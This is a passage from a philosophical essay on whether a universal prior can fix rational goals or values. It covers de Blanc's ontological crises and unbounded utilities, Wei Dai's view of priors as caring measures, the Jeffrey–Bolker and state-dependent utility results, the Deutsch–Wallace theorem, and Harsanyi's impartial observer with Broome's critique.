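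The commenter answered that good philosophers dislike arbitrariness, so an ideal philosopher might decide that every goal except seeking pleasure and avoiding pain is arbitrary. The case for a universal prior similarly relies on the idea that a reasoner should not start from arbitrary assumptions. But as another participant objected, avoiding arbitrary beliefs helps an agent achieve whatever goal it has, while giving up a goal because it is arbitrary usually does not. For example, an agent that wants to count grains of sand has a reason to correct its estimate of the size of the beach, but no comparable reason to stop caring about sand.

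That reply works for an agent with a settled goal. The commenter doubted that humans have goals in such a strong sense, suggesting that they have tendencies and vaguely worded ideals, and may have to do some philosophy before they have anything definite to protect. This seems right about many people, and it leaves room for reflection to change what they want. But their reflections may not all lead to the same conclusion. A shared dislike of arbitrariness is weak evidence that they would, because two people who have it could still disagree about whether pleasure is an arbitrary thing to want.

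### Goals that rest on false beliefs

Hume allowed two exceptions. We can call a desire unreasonable when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when someone chooses means that will not achieve the end. A prior bears on both.

The second exception is instrumental goals. These depend on an agent's probabilities, so the right prior can make some of them more rational than others, given the agent's terminal goals.

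The first exception is harder, because a terminal goal can itself refer to things that turn out not to exist. Peter de Blanc studied this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). By an agent's ontology, he means the model of the world that it uses to predict and evaluate the results of its actions. If the agent replaces its model with a better one, its old goal may no longer be well defined. In his example, an agent schooled in classical physics wants to keep part of a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. It then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined objects. The agent has to work out what its goal now means before it can plan again.

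De Blanc used a corridor to show how an agent might do this. The agent thinks the corridor has four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. It then learns that the corridor has five squares.

He translates between the two models by matching each new square to one old square or a mixture of several, and the new square gets the average utility of the old squares in its mixture. He searched by computer for the translation that came closest to letting each model stand in for the other when predicting movements and observations. In the best of ten runs, the new ends matched the old ends, the second square matched the old second, and the fourth matched the old third. The middle square was about half the old second and half the old third. The right-hand end therefore kept its utility of 1 and every other square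 got 0, as most people would expect.

The result is less obvious for an agent with another goal. If the agent had wanted to stand on the second square from the left, the same translation would give that square a utility of 1 and the middle square about 0.5. The agent learned from observation that there were five squares, but the middle square's utility comes from the method of translation. De Blanc called this method ad hoc, and it would take too much computation for large models. Even in the original example, he thought it just about plausible that the agent should stand one step from the right-hand end, since the corridor is longer than expected.

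Better beliefs can therefore force an agent to revise a terminal goal, but there is no sign that these revisions make agents' goals converge. An agent that wanted the left end of the corridor will still want it after the revision. Two agents that both wanted the right end could even come to want different things if they translated the goal differently.

Suppose a goal has no counterpart in the new model, as when someone wants only to please a god and then decides that the god does not exist. If she rules the god out completely, every outcome has the same utility for her and she has no reason to do anything. If she uses Solomonoff's prior, she does not rule out any computable world that contains the god. Since nothing else matters to her, she keeps trying to please it, even though she thinks there is only a very small probability that it exists. The change in her beliefs does not give her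 a new terminal goal in either case.

One can avoid the problem by defining utility over the agent's own perceptions, which keep the same form whatever model the agent adopts. The original version of AIXI does this with its reward signal. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because people who build an agent usually want it to change the world, and the reward signal is only a proxy for that.

### Unbounded utilities

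Small probabilities cause a different problem when there is no limit to how good or bad an outcome can be. This is the only case where a universal prior appears to rule out some utility functions.

Adding a bit to a program halves its weight in Solomonoff's prior, but a slightly longer program can describe a vastly larger number. Suppose that an agent's utility is the number of happy people, and that a program with a weight of 2^−100 describes a world with more than 2^100 happy people. That world adds more than 1 to the agent's expected utility. If there are infinitely many such worlds, the agent's expected utility is infinite.

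De Blanc (2007) proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* that there are in fact infinitely many. He considered an agent that assigns a positive probability to every computable environment consistent with its observations, and whose utility depends on what the environment outputs. The proof has three steps.

1. Number all the programs, and let B(n) be the largest output of any of the first n. No computable function keeps up with B(n). If one did, a program could use it to print a number larger than the supposed limit on its own output.
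2. The agent's probabilities have a computable lower limit, so they shrink no faster than a computable function allows. The utilities on offer in suitably chosen environments grow as fast as B(n).
3. Infinitely often, then, the utility in an environment is at least as large as 1 divided by its probability, and the environment contributes at least 1, in absolute value, to the sum.

Evidence can't rule out the troublesome environments, because they agree with everything the agent has observed so far and depart from ordinary expectations only afterwards. Bounded utilities always have a finite expected value, but in this setting no unbounded computable utility function has well-defined expected utilities.

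The second proof, in de Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), covers an agent that interacts with its environment indefinitely and cares about its whole sequence of perceptions. If its utility is unbounded above in a computable sense, the expected utility of every policy is either undefined or infinite. If its utility is also unbounded below, expected utility is undefined for every policy. Such an agent cannot use expected utility to choose between policies.

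The theorems establish only that a set of commitments is inconsistent, not which one to give up, so the prior doesn't necessarily show that the goal is defective, though it appears to. Besides a bounded utility function, de Blanc listed several options, including leaving some computable environments out of the prior and using an uncomputable utility function. One such function is the Kolmogorov complexity of the perceptions, which has no upper limit but always has a finite expected value. He also thought the paper's most questionable assumption was that an agent cares only about its perceptions, which he compared to caring about one's perception of family and friends instead of the people themselves. For utility functions defined on the world itself, the outcome depends on the function.

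A bounded utility function can also fail, by leaving the agent with no best policy. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* describes an agent that ought to take a certain action eventually but always does better by waiting one more step. For example, its utility might be 1 − 1/t if it first acts at step t, and 0 if it never acts. For any policy that acts at some point, there is then a better one that acts later. The paper excludes such cases by requiring utility functions to be continuous, which here means that events far enough in the future make almost no difference. The universal prior does not cause this problem, since the agent would face it even if it knew exactly what world it was in.

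Someone who keeps the universal prior and accepts a limit on utility has to change her attitude to risk. Suppose she used to measure utility by the number of happy people, n, and now uses n/(n + 1,000), which never reaches 1. She still thinks more happy people are always better, but she now prefers 1,000 for certain, with a utility of 0.5, to a 10% chance of 100,000, with an expected utility of about 0.1. Under her old measure, the gamble had ten times the expected utility of the certain option. A utilitarian who thinks every additional happy person matters equally would see this change as a substantial concession.

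But it does not favour happy people over anything else. An agent that wants as many statues as possible can use the same formula, with n as the number of statues, and have equally well-defined expected utilities. The two agents could share the universal prior and all their evidence and still compete for the same stone.

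## The view that a prior is a statement of what one cares about

Arguments that derive rational goals from a universal prior treat the prior as a belief, which could be right or wrong. In 2009 Wei Dai considered the possibility that the weights in a prior express a kind of preference. If they do, a person has to know what she cares about before she can know which prior to use, so she cannot use the prior to work out what to want.

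### Four readings of probability

In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Dai listed four interpretations of the weight that an agent gives to a possible world, meaning a complete history of a universe. He had considered or held all four at some point, and he saw a difficulty in each.

| Which worlds are real | What a world's weight means | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Only one | How likely it is to be the real one | Nothing explains why that world is the real one. Most possible worlds are lifeless, so we would have to be very lucky. |
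| All of them | How likely I am to be in it | Before I observe anything, I have no reason to favour any world, but the weights cannot all be equal. |
| Some more than others | How real it is | Nothing explains why some worlds are more real, and we know nothing about the process that makes them so. |
| All of them | How much I care about it | My concerns seem arbitrary, though perhaps I am allowed to have arbitrary values. |

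The weights cannot all be equal for the same reason that the principle of indifference fails for an infinite list of hypotheses. One participant suggested using calculus, which can spread probability evenly over the numbers between 0 and 1. Dai replied that probability cannot be spread evenly over all the whole numbers or all the real numbers. Another participant added that the numbers between 0 and 1 can be paired with all the real numbers, but the pairing turns an even spread over the first set into an uneven spread over the second.

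Dai thought arbitrariness was the main problem with every reading. A prior should represent total ignorance, but any particular set of weights contains information. Solomonoff's prior, for example, reveals which reference machine its user chose.

One might answer that nobody starts from total ignorance, because evolution has built useful information into our genes. Dai replied that we can trust this inherited prior only to the extent that evolution works like Bayesian updating. The inherited prior would then be the result of updating an earlier prior, which would have to represent total ignorance.

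He leaned towards the caring reading because it leaves the most room for arbitrariness. A mother does not have to derive her special concern for her own children from a state of ignorance. But he recognized that this reading might only turn a hard problem into a problem about values, which might never be solved.

### How a caring measure responds to evidence

A caring measure is a set of weights expressing how much an agent cares about each world. It is not obvious how evidence could change these weights. One participant imagined an altruist who sees a coin land tails but still cares about the worlds where it landed heads. She would still give tails a probability of about 1, and he asked what that number could mean if probability measures concern. He suggested that the probability also reflects how much she can influence each world.

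Dai's updateless decision theory makes this more exact. An updateless agent does not revise her weights. She chooses a plan that specifies what to do after each possible observation, and she judges the plan by its results in all worlds at their original weights. Let c(w) be how much she cares about world w, P(e | w) the chance of her observing e there, and U(a, w) the value of doing a there. If her response to e makes a difference only where she observes e, the best response is the act a with the highest value of

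Σ c(w) · P(e | w) · U(a, w)

An ordinary Bayesian with the prior c would divide every term by P(e). That number is the same for all acts, so she would choose the same act as the altruist. The altruist can therefore care about the heads worlds as much as before, but nothing she does after seeing tails will affect them.

Dai thought that ordinary updating approximates updateless theory well in most situations. The two can differ when an agent's response to one observation affects worlds where she observes something else, for instance because someone there has predicted her response. Otherwise, a caring measure leads to the same behaviour as a prior with the same weights.

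### Occam's razor as part of an agent's values

Suppose an agent's caring measure has the same weights as Solomonoff's prior. A world that takes 20 more bits to specify than another then matters to her about a millionth as much, so Occam's razor describes what she cares about. The counter-inductive agent cares most about worlds where patterns break. If all possible worlds are real, the two agents can agree about every fact and still prepare for different futures.

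Dai accepted this consequence. He wrote that if a prior states what one cares about, choosing the initial weights is a job for moral philosophy, as choosing a utility function already is. Relativism about morality therefore extends to induction. If ways of caring about worlds are correct only by someone's standards, then so is the rule that one should expect the sun to rise tomorrow.

A moral realist could also adopt the caring reading and hold that we objectively ought to care more about simple worlds, which would make one prior objectively right. But that prior would then be objective only if values are, so using it to argue for moral realism would be circular.

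Dai thought that preferences are open to argument. He pointed out that moral philosophers argue about what people should prefer, although their arguments are usually much weaker than arguments about rationality. When another participant objected that preferences are a starting point and cannot be argued about, Dai replied that he did not know what many of his own preferences should be and could find out only by listening to arguments.

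Someone else compared this to running a computer program. The code determines what the program will do, but a person who has the code may not know the result. Arguments could help someone discover preferences that were already fixed in the same way. This explains how a person can be wrong about her own caring measure, but it does not give two people with different measures any reason to agree.

### Caring only about the worlds where one wins

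A participant in the thread objected that this view would make the difference between a creationist and a rational atheist a matter of taste. He also asked why anyone should keep a prior on which horrible things can happen to them, such as being killed. If no fact determines which world is real, he argued, it would be more pleasant to choose a "wishful thinking" prior, on which everything turns out as one wants.

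Dai answered that thinking something does not make it so, even if a prior states what one cares about. The right decision still depends lawfully on the agent's preferences, and people do not care only about the worlds where things go well. Someone who cares about the other worlds has a reason to improve them. She does not stop caring about them to get a better score, just as she does not rewrite her utility function to give everything infinite utility.

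The objector still saw no reason to single out simple worlds. He argued that there are infinitely many worlds where he wins easily or by default, and asked why he should spend effort on those that are hard to improve. He added that there are also worlds where success depends on how much of one's skin is covered in red body paint. He found a preference for simplicity alien to the human mind.

His point about winning by default is weaker than it looks, because worlds where the agent wins whatever she does cannot affect her choices. Suppose she gives those worlds 99% of her concern and ordinary worlds 1%. Carrying an umbrella makes no difference in the 99%, so her choice depends only on the ordinary worlds, and she carries it exactly when anyone else with her tastes would. A wishful thinker would behave strangely only if she cared about worlds where strange behaviour helps her. For example,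 she might buy a lottery ticket because she cares mostly about worlds where it wins.

Dai asked the objector whether he would put all his money into lottery tickets if a watertight argument showed that all possible worlds are real. If not, he already cared more about simple worlds. Dai suggested that ordinary wishful thinking occurs because the brain evolved to reward itself for anticipating good experiences, even when the anticipation comes from bad reasoning. On this account, the wishful thinker miscalculates what follows from her prior rather than having a different one.

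The objector conceded that this was a good point and said he would have to think about it. He had tried wishful thinking when he was younger and then experienced failure. He took this as evidence that his experience would continue in the kind of world the simplicity prior predicts. But a wishful thinker could treat his failures as events in a world she hardly cares about, so his inference already depends on the weights in dispute.

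Dai's replies explain why hardly anyone chooses by wishful thinking, but they don't identify a mistake in someone who sincerely cares only about the worlds where her lottery ticket wins. If a prior is a statement of what one cares about, she isn't making a mistake. Anyone who finds that unbelievable has a reason to reject this view of priors.

### How strongly people prefer simplicity

In 2014 the mathematician Scott Garrabrant defended the caring reading in a bolder form. He held that all mathematically possible worlds are real and that none is more real than any other, and he weighted them by simplicity as a matter of preference. Benya (2014), in *I like simplicity, but not THAT much*, agreed with most of this but questioned the weights. (Benya is the username of Benja Fallenstein, also a mathematician.)

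If every possible experience occurs, some version of the reader is about to see purple pumpkins fall from the sky. On this view, she can ignore the pumpkins because she cares much more about the simpler worlds where they don't fall. She can't assume that her own world is simple, even if physicists discover simple laws that fit every experiment. If someone had interfered with the Earth's history so that orchids never evolved, but left the laws of physics alone, scientists there would find the same laws and wrongly conclude that those laws alone had produced their world. For all we know, someone intervened in our own world to add orchids.

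Benya then imagined that everyone on Earth hears a voice announce that they live in a multiverse where no world is more real than another. A person could plan to act as if existence comes in degrees until something this plainly disorderly happens, and only then start caring about all the worlds. If the announcement adds 300 bits to the description of a world, Solomonoff's weights reduce that world's importance by a factor of about 10^90. The plan would then be silly, because the worlds where the person switches hardly count. But Benya thought it was a good plan. Benya cared less about worlds with one disorderly event, but nowhere near that much less, and thought that ignoring real differences in existence could be a far worse mistake.

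Garrabrant's first reaction had been similar, but he came to think that he might care about simplicity that much. He pictured each world as an infinite string of bits that starts with a program and is random after that. If all strings matter equally, short programs get more weight because a larger share of strings begins with each one, as in the derivation of Occam's razor from indifference. Benya replied that this did not address the difficulty. That seems right, because counting strings instead of programs cannot show that someone's intuitive concern for worlds with one strange event is mistaken.

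Dai was also wary of turning Solomonoff's weights into values. He noted that the original argument for the universal prior was that it could not differ too much from the right prior, whatever that was. Similarly, a human brain contains a finite amount of information, so how a person distributes her concern over worlds cannot differ too much from some universal prior. An agent that used the universal prior might therefore look reasonable to us while having the wrong values. Dai thought progress would require a better understanding of what it means to say that a person has certain values, or should have them.

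Daniel Kokotajlo, who commented on Benya's post, thought the strategy was too easy, because one can make any theory fit ordinary behaviour by choosing one's values to suit. Suppose someone believes that a teapot orbits the Sun between Mars and Jupiter, and also that the universe is so large that everything physically possible happens somewhere. He could say that he cares most about the copies of himself whose solar systems contain such a teapot, and no observation would count against him. Garrabrant admitted that he saw no objective difference between this and his own view. He compared his preference for simple worlds to his view that killing is bad, which he also held without thinking it rested on a further principle.

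In Kokotajlo's other example, two groups make different predictions about a large physics experiment because their simplicity priors use different languages. On the caring reading, the groups have an ethical disagreement, and the experiment cannot show that either was wrong. The group whose prediction fails can say that it must be in a more complicated world after all. It will still adjust its plans, because evidence affects a caring measure in the same way as it affects a prior, and the two groups may soon behave alike. But we would ordinarily also say that one group made a bad prediction, and the caring reading does not allow this.

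Garrabrant also agreed that he would abandon his own weights if someone proved that an objective measure existed. He thought of each world as having a single weight, which could turn out to be subjective or objective. Most preferences are not conditional in this way. Someone who loves music, for example, does not expect to defer to a discovery about how much music objectively matters. Garrabrant's willingness to defer suggests that his weights were partly a substitute for a belief he thought he could not justify.

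### The Jeffrey–Bolker transformation

Formal decision theory may seem to support the caring reading, because we cannot always separate an agent's beliefs from her values by looking at her preferences. The clearest case is the theory that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed and the mathematician Ethan Bolker axiomatized. In it, an agent has preferences between propositions, such as "I have a swim with friends". A proposition's utility is the average utility of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities.

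Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, set out how far such preferences determine the agent's probabilities. Fix the zero of the utility scale so that a proposition that is true in every world has utility 0. If P and U represent an agent's preferences, so do

P′(A) = P(A) · (1 + cU(A))

U′(A) = aU(A) / (1 + cU(A))

for any numbers a and c, provided that a is positive and 1 + cU(A) is positive for every proposition A. With this zero point, no other probabilities and utilities represent the same preferences.

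The result requires a complete and continuous ranking of propositions, in which "A or B" lies between A and B if the two cannot both be true. A further axiom ensures that comparisons of probability do not depend on which propositions the agent uses to make them. The ranking leaves out the contradiction, which has probability zero. Every other proposition must have a probability above zero and be divisible into more specific propositions.

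Take two worlds that an agent considers equally likely, with utilities 1 and −1, and let a = 1 and c = 0.5.

| | Better world | Worse world |
|---|---|---|
| Original probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Original utility | 1 | −1 |
| New probability | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| New utility | 0.67 | −2 |
| Probability × utility, in both cases | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The first description fits someone who thinks both worlds are equally likely and would gain as much from the better one as she would lose from the worse one. The second fits an optimist who would lose more from the worse world than she would gain from the better one. Both people rank the better world first, then not knowing which world they are in, which has an expected utility of 0, and then the worse world. They also rank all other propositions in the same order, because U′ increases whenever U does.

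Within the limits on c, the probability of the better world can take any value strictly between 0 and 1. But the choice of c also determines every other probability, because the transformation multiplies P(A) by 1 + cU(A). The probabilities of two propositions with the same utility therefore change by the same factor, and a proposition with utility 0 keeps its old probability. If the agent is indifferent to how a coin lands, and the result has no connection with anything she cares about, both descriptions give heads the same probability.

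The caring reading needs much more freedom than this. To redescribe the counter-inductive agent as someone with Solomonoff's prior, the ratio between the two priors would have to be a straight-line function of her utility. There is no reason to expect that, since how long a pattern lasts and how much she likes the result are usually unrelated. A much wider range of changes to the prior and utility can leave their product the same if one looks only at a fixed set of acts, but not if one also considers her preferences between all propositions.

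If an agent's utilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, her preferences fix her probabilities completely, because any value of c other than 0 would make some probability negative. Broome points out that both limits must be absent. Some agents adopt a bounded utility function to avoid infinite expectations under the universal prior, and their preferences are then not guaranteed to fix their probabilities.

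The new description can also change what an agent's acts are evidence for. Suppose a walker is equally likely to take or leave her umbrella, and the chance of rain is 0.5 either way. Her utility is 1 if it stays dry and she has no umbrella, −1 if it rains and she has none, and 0 if she has one. Under the new description with c = 0.5, the chance of rain is still 0.5 if she takes the umbrella but falls to 0.25 if she leaves it. If she is sure that her umbrella has no bearing on the weather, the new description misrepresents her beliefs, even though it fits her preferences equally well.

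### State-dependent utility

Savage's theory rules out this second description. It uses states of nature, such as rain, whose probabilities do not depend on what the agent does. An act assigns an outcome to each state, and the agent has preferences over all such assignments. Broome notes that some of these assignments are causally impossible, since no one can make fine weather depend on the toss of a coin. He adds that Jeffrey saw avoiding them as the main advantage of his own theory. An agent in Savage's theory has preferences over many more prospects than one in Jeffrey's, so her preferences determine her probabilities more tightly.

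Savage would find out which of two events an agent thinks more likely by offering her a prize on one or the other and seeing which bet she prefers. One of his axioms requires her to choose the same event whatever the prize. The method fails if the value of the prize depends on the event. In 1971 the mathematician Robert Aumann gave Savage the example of a man whose wife is about to have a dangerous operation. The man may prefer to bet on her survival rather than her death because money would mean little to him without her, so his choice does not show that he thinks she will probably live.

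In standard notation, Savage's agent maximises Σ P(s) · U(f(s)), where f(s) is the outcome of act f in state s. With state-dependent utility, the sum becomes Σ P(s) · U(f(s), s). One can then replace P with any other probabilities P′ that give positive weight to the same states, and replace U(x, s) with

U′(x, s) = P(s) · U(x, s) / P′(s)

Each act's expected utility stays the same, as each crop's did for the two farmers. This is possible even if the agent satisfies all of Savage's axioms, because his theorem covers only representations in which an outcome has the same utility in every state.

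In 1990, the statisticians Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld used exchange rates to show that this condition is partly a convention. In a simple version, a dollar will be worth either 100 yen or 200 yen tomorrow, and an agent is indifferent between winning a dollar in the first case and winning a dollar in the second. If a dollar has the same utility in both cases, she must think them equally likely. The same prizes can be described as 100 yen in the first case and 200 yen in the second. If instead a yen has the same utility in both cases, and 200 yen are worth twice as much to her as 100, she must think the first case twice as likely as the second, which gives it a probability of 2/3.

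Savage's approach needs constant acts, which give the same outcome in every state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* reports that Gaifman and Liu (2018) obtained essentially the same result as Savage with only two constant acts. This assumption is weaker, but an agent must still value each outcome the same in every state, and we cannot tell from her choices alone that she does.

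One response is to stop trying to extract beliefs from preferences. Joyce (1999), in defending causal decision theory, called it wrong-headed to understand practical rationality by reducing the laws of rational belief in this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists regard a preference as a judgment that explains a person's choices, not as a disposition to make them. They can treat beliefs in the same way. If the husband in Aumann's example says he expects his wife to die, his bet on her survival is no reason to doubt him.

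Dai's argument that a prior states what one cares about does not depend on these formal results. He was unsure what a belief over possible worlds could be about, and that doubt would remain even if every agent's preferences determined a single set of weights.

### The Deutsch–Wallace theorem

When the wishful thinker asked why he should not choose his own weights, a participant in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* offered quantum mechanics as a counterexample. On the many-worlds interpretation, a measurement with several possible results produces a separate branch of the universe for each result. Every branch has an amplitude, a number whose squared size gives the branch's weight. Under the Born rule, the probability of a result equals this weight. Since every result happens, it is unclear what "probability" could mean here, but the participant argued that only one set of weights is consistent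 and that nobody can choose a different one.

The physicist David Deutsch published the first version of the argument in 1999. He claimed that a rational agent who knows the amplitudes and accepts the many-worlds interpretation must choose as if the Born rule gave the probabilities. The philosopher David Wallace developed it into a theorem, which he presented at length in *The Emergent Multiverse* (2012). Besides continuity conditions and assumptions about which acts are physically available, he relies on these principles:

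- **Ordering:** the agent can rank all the acts available to her.
- **Diachronic consistency:** if all her successors, the people she becomes in the different branches, would prefer one way of continuing to another, she prefers it beforehand.
- **Macrostate indifference:** she does not care about microscopic differences that leave the large-scale situation the same.
- **Branching indifference:** she does not care about a split that leaves everyone's rewards unchanged.
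- **State supervenience:** her preferences between acts depend only on the physical state in which they leave her branch.

Suppose that measuring a particle's spin produces two branches, one with spin up and one with spin down, each with a weight of 1/2. One bet pays a prize for up and another pays the same prize for down. Suppose also that the agent can erase all record of the spin afterwards. Each bet then leads to one branch with the prize and one without it, both with a weight of 1/2. The final physical states are the same, so the bets followed by erasure are equally good. Erasure changes nobody's reward, so the bets without erasure are equally good too. The agent must therefore give equal importance to branches of equal weight.

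If two branches have weights 1/3 and 2/3, the agent can imagine splitting the larger one into two equal parts without changing anyone's reward. The three resulting branches each have weight 1/3 and count equally, so the larger branch must count twice as much as the smaller one. Continuity extends the result to irrational weights.

Someone who counted branches would disagree. She would give each of the two original branches a half, but after the larger one split, she would give its two parts a total of two thirds. Branching indifference rules out this policy. Wallace defended branching indifference by arguing that branches have no definite number, because a finer description of the same physical state yields more of them. Branching also happens constantly, so nobody could keep count in practice.

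In 2004 the philosopher Hilary Greaves proposed that the weights in this result measure how much an agent cares about each of her successors, and introduced the term "caring measure" for them. An agent who knows the physics and is about to make a measurement knows that she will have a successor in every branch, so she is not uncertain about what will happen. Greaves and the philosopher Wayne Myrvold later argued that agents who think this way can still learn from the frequencies they observe. If the theorem is sound, the weights are the same for all rational agents, so a weight can measure caring without being a matter of taste.

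The philosopher Huw Price objected in 2010 that an agent may have preferences about the whole set of branches that do not reduce to preferences about what happens inside each one. Suppose that one act gives every successor 40 units of utility and another gives 100 to half of them, by weight, and nothing to the rest. According to the theorem, the agent should choose the second act, because its average is 50. But she might refuse to leave half of her successors with nothing for the benefit of the other half. Both groups exist in many-worlds quantum mechanics, so the decision is more like dividing goods among different people. In a single world, only one result would occur and nobody would lose out for someone else's gain.

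Wallace replies by appealing to consistency over time. Suppose the agent plans for her luckier successors to turn down an extra 10 units, because accepting would increase the inequality. Once the branches have separated, refusing helps no one, so those successors will want to accept. Since branching never stops, Wallace thought that an agent whose successors kept rejecting her plans in this way could hardly act at all. Defenders of the theorem add that nobody has a better explanation of why probabilities should guide action in a single world.

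But the luckier successors might care about equality as much as she did, and refuse the extra units for that reason. Their plans would then be consistent over time. State supervenience excludes such plans because it requires each successor to disregard what happens in other branches. Living that way may be sensible, but the requirement is a substantive claim about what people should care about, so Price's objection seems to succeed against the claim that rationality alone determines the weights.

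The theorem also applies only to branches of a single quantum state. A universal prior would have to assign weights to worlds with different laws, which the theorem does not do. The participant who brought up quantum mechanics admitted that he had never seen even an attempt to explain how to weigh quantum worlds against others.

Even where the theorem applies, it takes the value of each reward as given. Suppose one agent wants a forest to survive and another wants it to burn. Both can accept every axiom and give the two branches of a measurement the same weights, 1/3 and 2/3. If the forest survives only in the branch with weight 2/3, the first agent will prefer the measurement to a fair coin toss that decides whether the forest survives, and the second will prefer the coin toss.

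## How a shared prior over agents could lead them to the same choices

Agents that share a prior over worlds can still want opposite things, as when one wants a forest to survive and another wants it to burn. They can also share a prior over agents, which describes how common each kind of agent is, or how likely one was to have been each of them. Some writers think this could lead agents with different goals to settle on one policy. In the older version of this argument, each agent imagines that it might have been any of the others. In the newer version, agents that never meet act as if they had struck a bargain.

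### Harsanyi on beliefs and tastes

The economist John Harsanyi held that rational people with the same information have the same beliefs, so they start from a common prior. He built this into his 1967–68 model of games, in which every player has a type that includes her tastes and private information. Chance draws the types from a distribution that all the players know, and each player then learns her own type and updates by Bayes' rule. Before learning their types, two strangers haggling over a house would therefore have the same beliefs about what buyers and sellers are like. Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, notes that Bayesians disagree about whether there is a common prior.

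Harsanyi made a parallel claim about tastes. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, began with someone who has a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and wants to give it to the friend who would enjoy it most. She has to compare her friends' utilities, although she has direct access only to her own mind. He wrote the utility of a person i as

U_i(A_i) = V(A_i, R_i)

where A_i stands for her resources and circumstances, and R_i lists the psychological characteristics that explain her tastes, which come from her genes, education and experience. V represents the laws of psychology, so it is the same for everyone. Harsanyi admitted that we know little about these laws and will often make mistakes, especially about people from very different cultures.

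One can then treat R_i as part of what people compare. Someone might be asked whether she would prefer to be rich with a banker's tastes or poor with a shoemaker's, instead of just whether she prefers wealth to leisure. Economists call preferences of this kind extended preferences. Harsanyi argued that everyone has the same extended preferences, because once the causes of taste are part of what is compared, nothing is left that could make two people's preferences differ.

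### The impartial observer

To find a basis for moral judgments, Harsanyi imagined an observer who compares policies for a society without knowing which of its n members he will be. The observer has an equal chance of being each member, and would take on that person's tastes as well as circumstances. The economist William Vickrey had proposed a simpler version in 1945, in which the observer is uncertain only about his income.

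In Mongin's reconstruction, Harsanyi's argument needs four assumptions:

- **Expected utility:** the observer's extended preferences follow the usual theory of choice under risk.
- **Equal chance:** he judges a policy as a lottery that gives him a 1/n chance of being each person.
- **Consideration of others:** when he compares two situations for the same person, he accepts that person's own preference.
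- **Uniformity:** all observers have the same extended preferences.

It follows that every observer ranks policies by the average utility

w(x) = (1/n) Σ u_j(x)

where u_j(x) is the utility of person j under policy x. If one policy gives three people utilities of 9, 3 and 3 and another gives them 6, 5 and 5, the observer prefers the second, because its average is 5.33 and not 5. A shared prior over who one might have been would then lead everyone to the same moral ranking.

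The equal chances come from the principle of indifference. Mongin distinguishes two steps, from impartiality to ignorance and from ignorance to equal probabilities, and finds neither logically compelling. With a finite list of actual people, equal chances are at least a natural choice. If the observer might have been any possible agent, the list is infinite, so he would need something like a universal prior over agents.

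### Causes and objects of preference

Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, rejected the uniformity assumption. He argued that Harsanyi had confused what causes a preference with what the preference is about. Suppose that a person cares more about comfort, c, and less about excitement, e, as her age t increases, and that this function represents her preferences between them at each age:

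U = (t/100) · log c + (1 − t/100) · log e

Take a life with c = 100 and e = 10, whose logarithms to base 10 are 2 and 1. U rises from 1.3 when she is 30 to 1.6 when she is 60. If we multiply U by 100/t, the value instead falls from 4.33 to 2.67, but her ranking of combinations of comfort and excitement at any age stays the same. Since both functions represent the same rankings, neither contains any information about whether she likes getting older.

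Harsanyi's V has the same structure. It is a single formula that contains a separate ranking for each set of causes, so people can all use the same formula and still have different rankings, just as people of different ages do.

Broome gave himself as an example. He preferred being an academic, with an academic's values and pay, to being a financial adviser, with a financial adviser's, because he valued adding to knowledge. He knew that he would care less about knowledge if he were a financial adviser, and he expected a financial adviser to have the opposite preference. Including the upbringing that produced each set of values in the comparison does not help, because his own upbringing still determines how he compares the two.

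Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, argue that people can have extended preferences even though nobody can become someone else. People often prefer things they know will not happen. For example, someone who knows she will stay ill can still prefer to be well. But Greaves and Lederman agree with Broome that extended preferences differ from person to person, even when everyone is fully informed and rational in the ordinary sense.

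Mongin reached the same conclusion by distinguishing preferences from predictions. Two observers who know all the laws of psychology will agree about how satisfied a banker and a shoemaker are, but they may not choose the same life. The banker may want to be poor and light-hearted, and the shoemaker rich and worried, even though each fully understands what the other's life is like.

### What survives Broome's objection

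Broome accepted most of another argument that Harsanyi had mixed with this one. Someone who took on all of a banker's characteristics would keep nothing of his own personality. The banker's life would therefore be exactly as good for him as it is for the banker, and the same is true for anyone else who imagines being the banker.

This yields shared preferences only if people prefer whichever life would be better for them. Broome denied this for extended preferences, because whether a banker is better off than an academic can hardly depend on what a third person prefers. At most, he thought, rational and well-informed people would prefer the better life when there is a fact about which is better. He doubted that there always is such a fact, because no objective scale ranks every amount of knowledge against every amount of luxury.

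Some agreement is still possible. Broome was sure that some lives are objectively better than others and that we can compare different people's well-being. Observers who recognised these facts would agree about what is good, but they would not have learned it from a shared prior or from the laws of psychology.

Without uniformity, each observer i has his own formula. If observers may also have different priors over who they might be, it becomes

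w_i(x) = Σ p_i(j) · u_ij(x)

where p_i(j) is his probability of being person j, and u_ij(x) is the utility he assigns to being j under policy x. Suppose a reform moves money from financial advisers to academics. Two observers can agree on equal chances of being either, and also agree that the reform is good for academics and bad for financial advisers. If one puts the academics' gain at 3 and the advisers' loss at 2, and the other puts them at 2 and 3, they will still disagree about the reform.

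Combining such rankings into one is difficult, as a case based on an argument by Greaves and Lederman illustrates. Olga and Neil each want a promotion, but each thinks the other would have a better life without one. Both would rather be Olga without a promotion than Neil with one, and both would rather be Neil without a promotion than Olga with one. A combined ranking that respects these shared preferences and lets each person decide what is better for their own life goes in a circle: Olga promoted ranks above Olga not promoted, which ranks above Neil promoted, which ranks above Neil not promoted, which ranks above Olga promoted. Harsanyi avoided such circles by assuming that observers accept each person's preferences about that person's own life, but Olga and Neil don't accept each other's preferences about being promoted.

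Even if all observers agreed completely, they would agree only in their moral judgments. Harsanyi distinguished a person's moral preferences from her personal ones. For example, a banker can admit that higher taxes would be best from behind the veil of ignorance and still want lower taxes.

### Bargains between agents that never meet

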